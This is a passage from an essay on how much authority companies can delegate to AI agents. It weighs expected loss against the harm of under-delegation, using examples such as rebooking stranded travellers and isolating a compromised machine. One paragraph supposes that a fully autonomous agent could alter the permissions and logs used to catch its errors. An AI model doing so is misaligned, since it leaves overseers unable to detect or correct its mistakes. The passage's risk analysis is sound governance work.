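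Some losses also fall on many companies at once, and no single company counts them all. Han examined more than 24 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two automated underwriting systems handled between 78% and 90% of the automated decisions each year. He presents this as evidence that lenders depend on the same systems, not that those systems have failed. A lender that estimated severity from its own loans would miss the cost of an error that reached most of the market on the same day. The residual-loss rule can't correct for any of this by itself, so liability rules or regulators would have to make companies include other people's losses in *S*.

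The most valuable tasks may be the ones that nobody can check. A company can verify a refund in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a new pricing strategy or research plan was any good. Arora and colleagues would rule out an agent if its outcomes can't be verified or its actions are irreversible or high-stakes. They also want a team to state in advance what advantage would justify using an agent, such as cutting hospital discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. These criteria lead them to reject an agent for code review, because a simpler system would do.

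Taken literally, their ban on irreversible actions would exclude the booking agent, and perhaps their own hospital agent, which they accept because a clinician signs every discharge. The ban works better as a rule about single actions than about whole agents. An agent can develop a pricing strategy that nobody can verify, as long as the company first tries it on a few routes where a mistake would be affordable. The expected loss stays low because *S* is small, even though *c* is close to zero. This approach gives up some of the value, since small trials are slower and some decisions can't be tried on a small scale. It also fails if managers routinely approve strategies they don't understand, because the agent then has more authority in practice than it was formally given.

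### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. This conclusion is stricter than the residual-loss rule, which in principle allows any amount of authority if the expected loss is low enough.

In practice the two may not be far apart. Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind describe fully autonomous agents as free to pursue any number of sub-goals without explicit checks or permissions. For such an agent, *c* is close to zero and nothing limits *S*, so the company would need an error rate far lower than any test could demonstrate. An agent with unlimited authority could also change the permissions and logs that the company uses to catch its errors, which would invalidate earlier measurements of *c*. The researchers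 add that people would have to trust a fully autonomous agent with moral decisions. They think today's agents are badly equipped for such decisions and that people may never choose to let agents make them.

The opposing argument is that withholding autonomy also does harm, which is easy to overlook because it never appears in an incident log. Bhati uses the term "under-delegation" for the error of having an expensive engineer do repetitive work that an agent could do safely behind good checks. Customers can be harmed too. Suppose a storm strands 1,000 of the travel company's customers, and each of 20 employees needs ten minutes to rebook one person. The last customer waits more than eight hours. If the agent rebooks everyone within minutes and gets 3% of the bookings wrong, the same employees can correct those 30 bookings in 15 minutes, provided they can tell which ones are wrong.

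A fair comparison also counts human errors. If tired employees would have got 4% of the bookings wrong, requiring people to handle them would have caused more mistakes as well as longer waits. A company that considers the agent's expected loss but not the loss from using people instead will delegate too little.

But this is an argument for giving the agent authority over rebooking, where staff can find and correct its mistakes. The agent could do all the rebooking under a fare cap, without the power to change its own permissions. Cases are harder when a useful action is both urgent and irreversible, such as shutting down a compromised payment system at night. Even then, the company can often prepare a milder action in advance. Armesto and Kolb suggest letting a security agent isolate a compromised machine but not delete its data, which stops most of the immediate damage and leaves the irreversible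 decision to a person.
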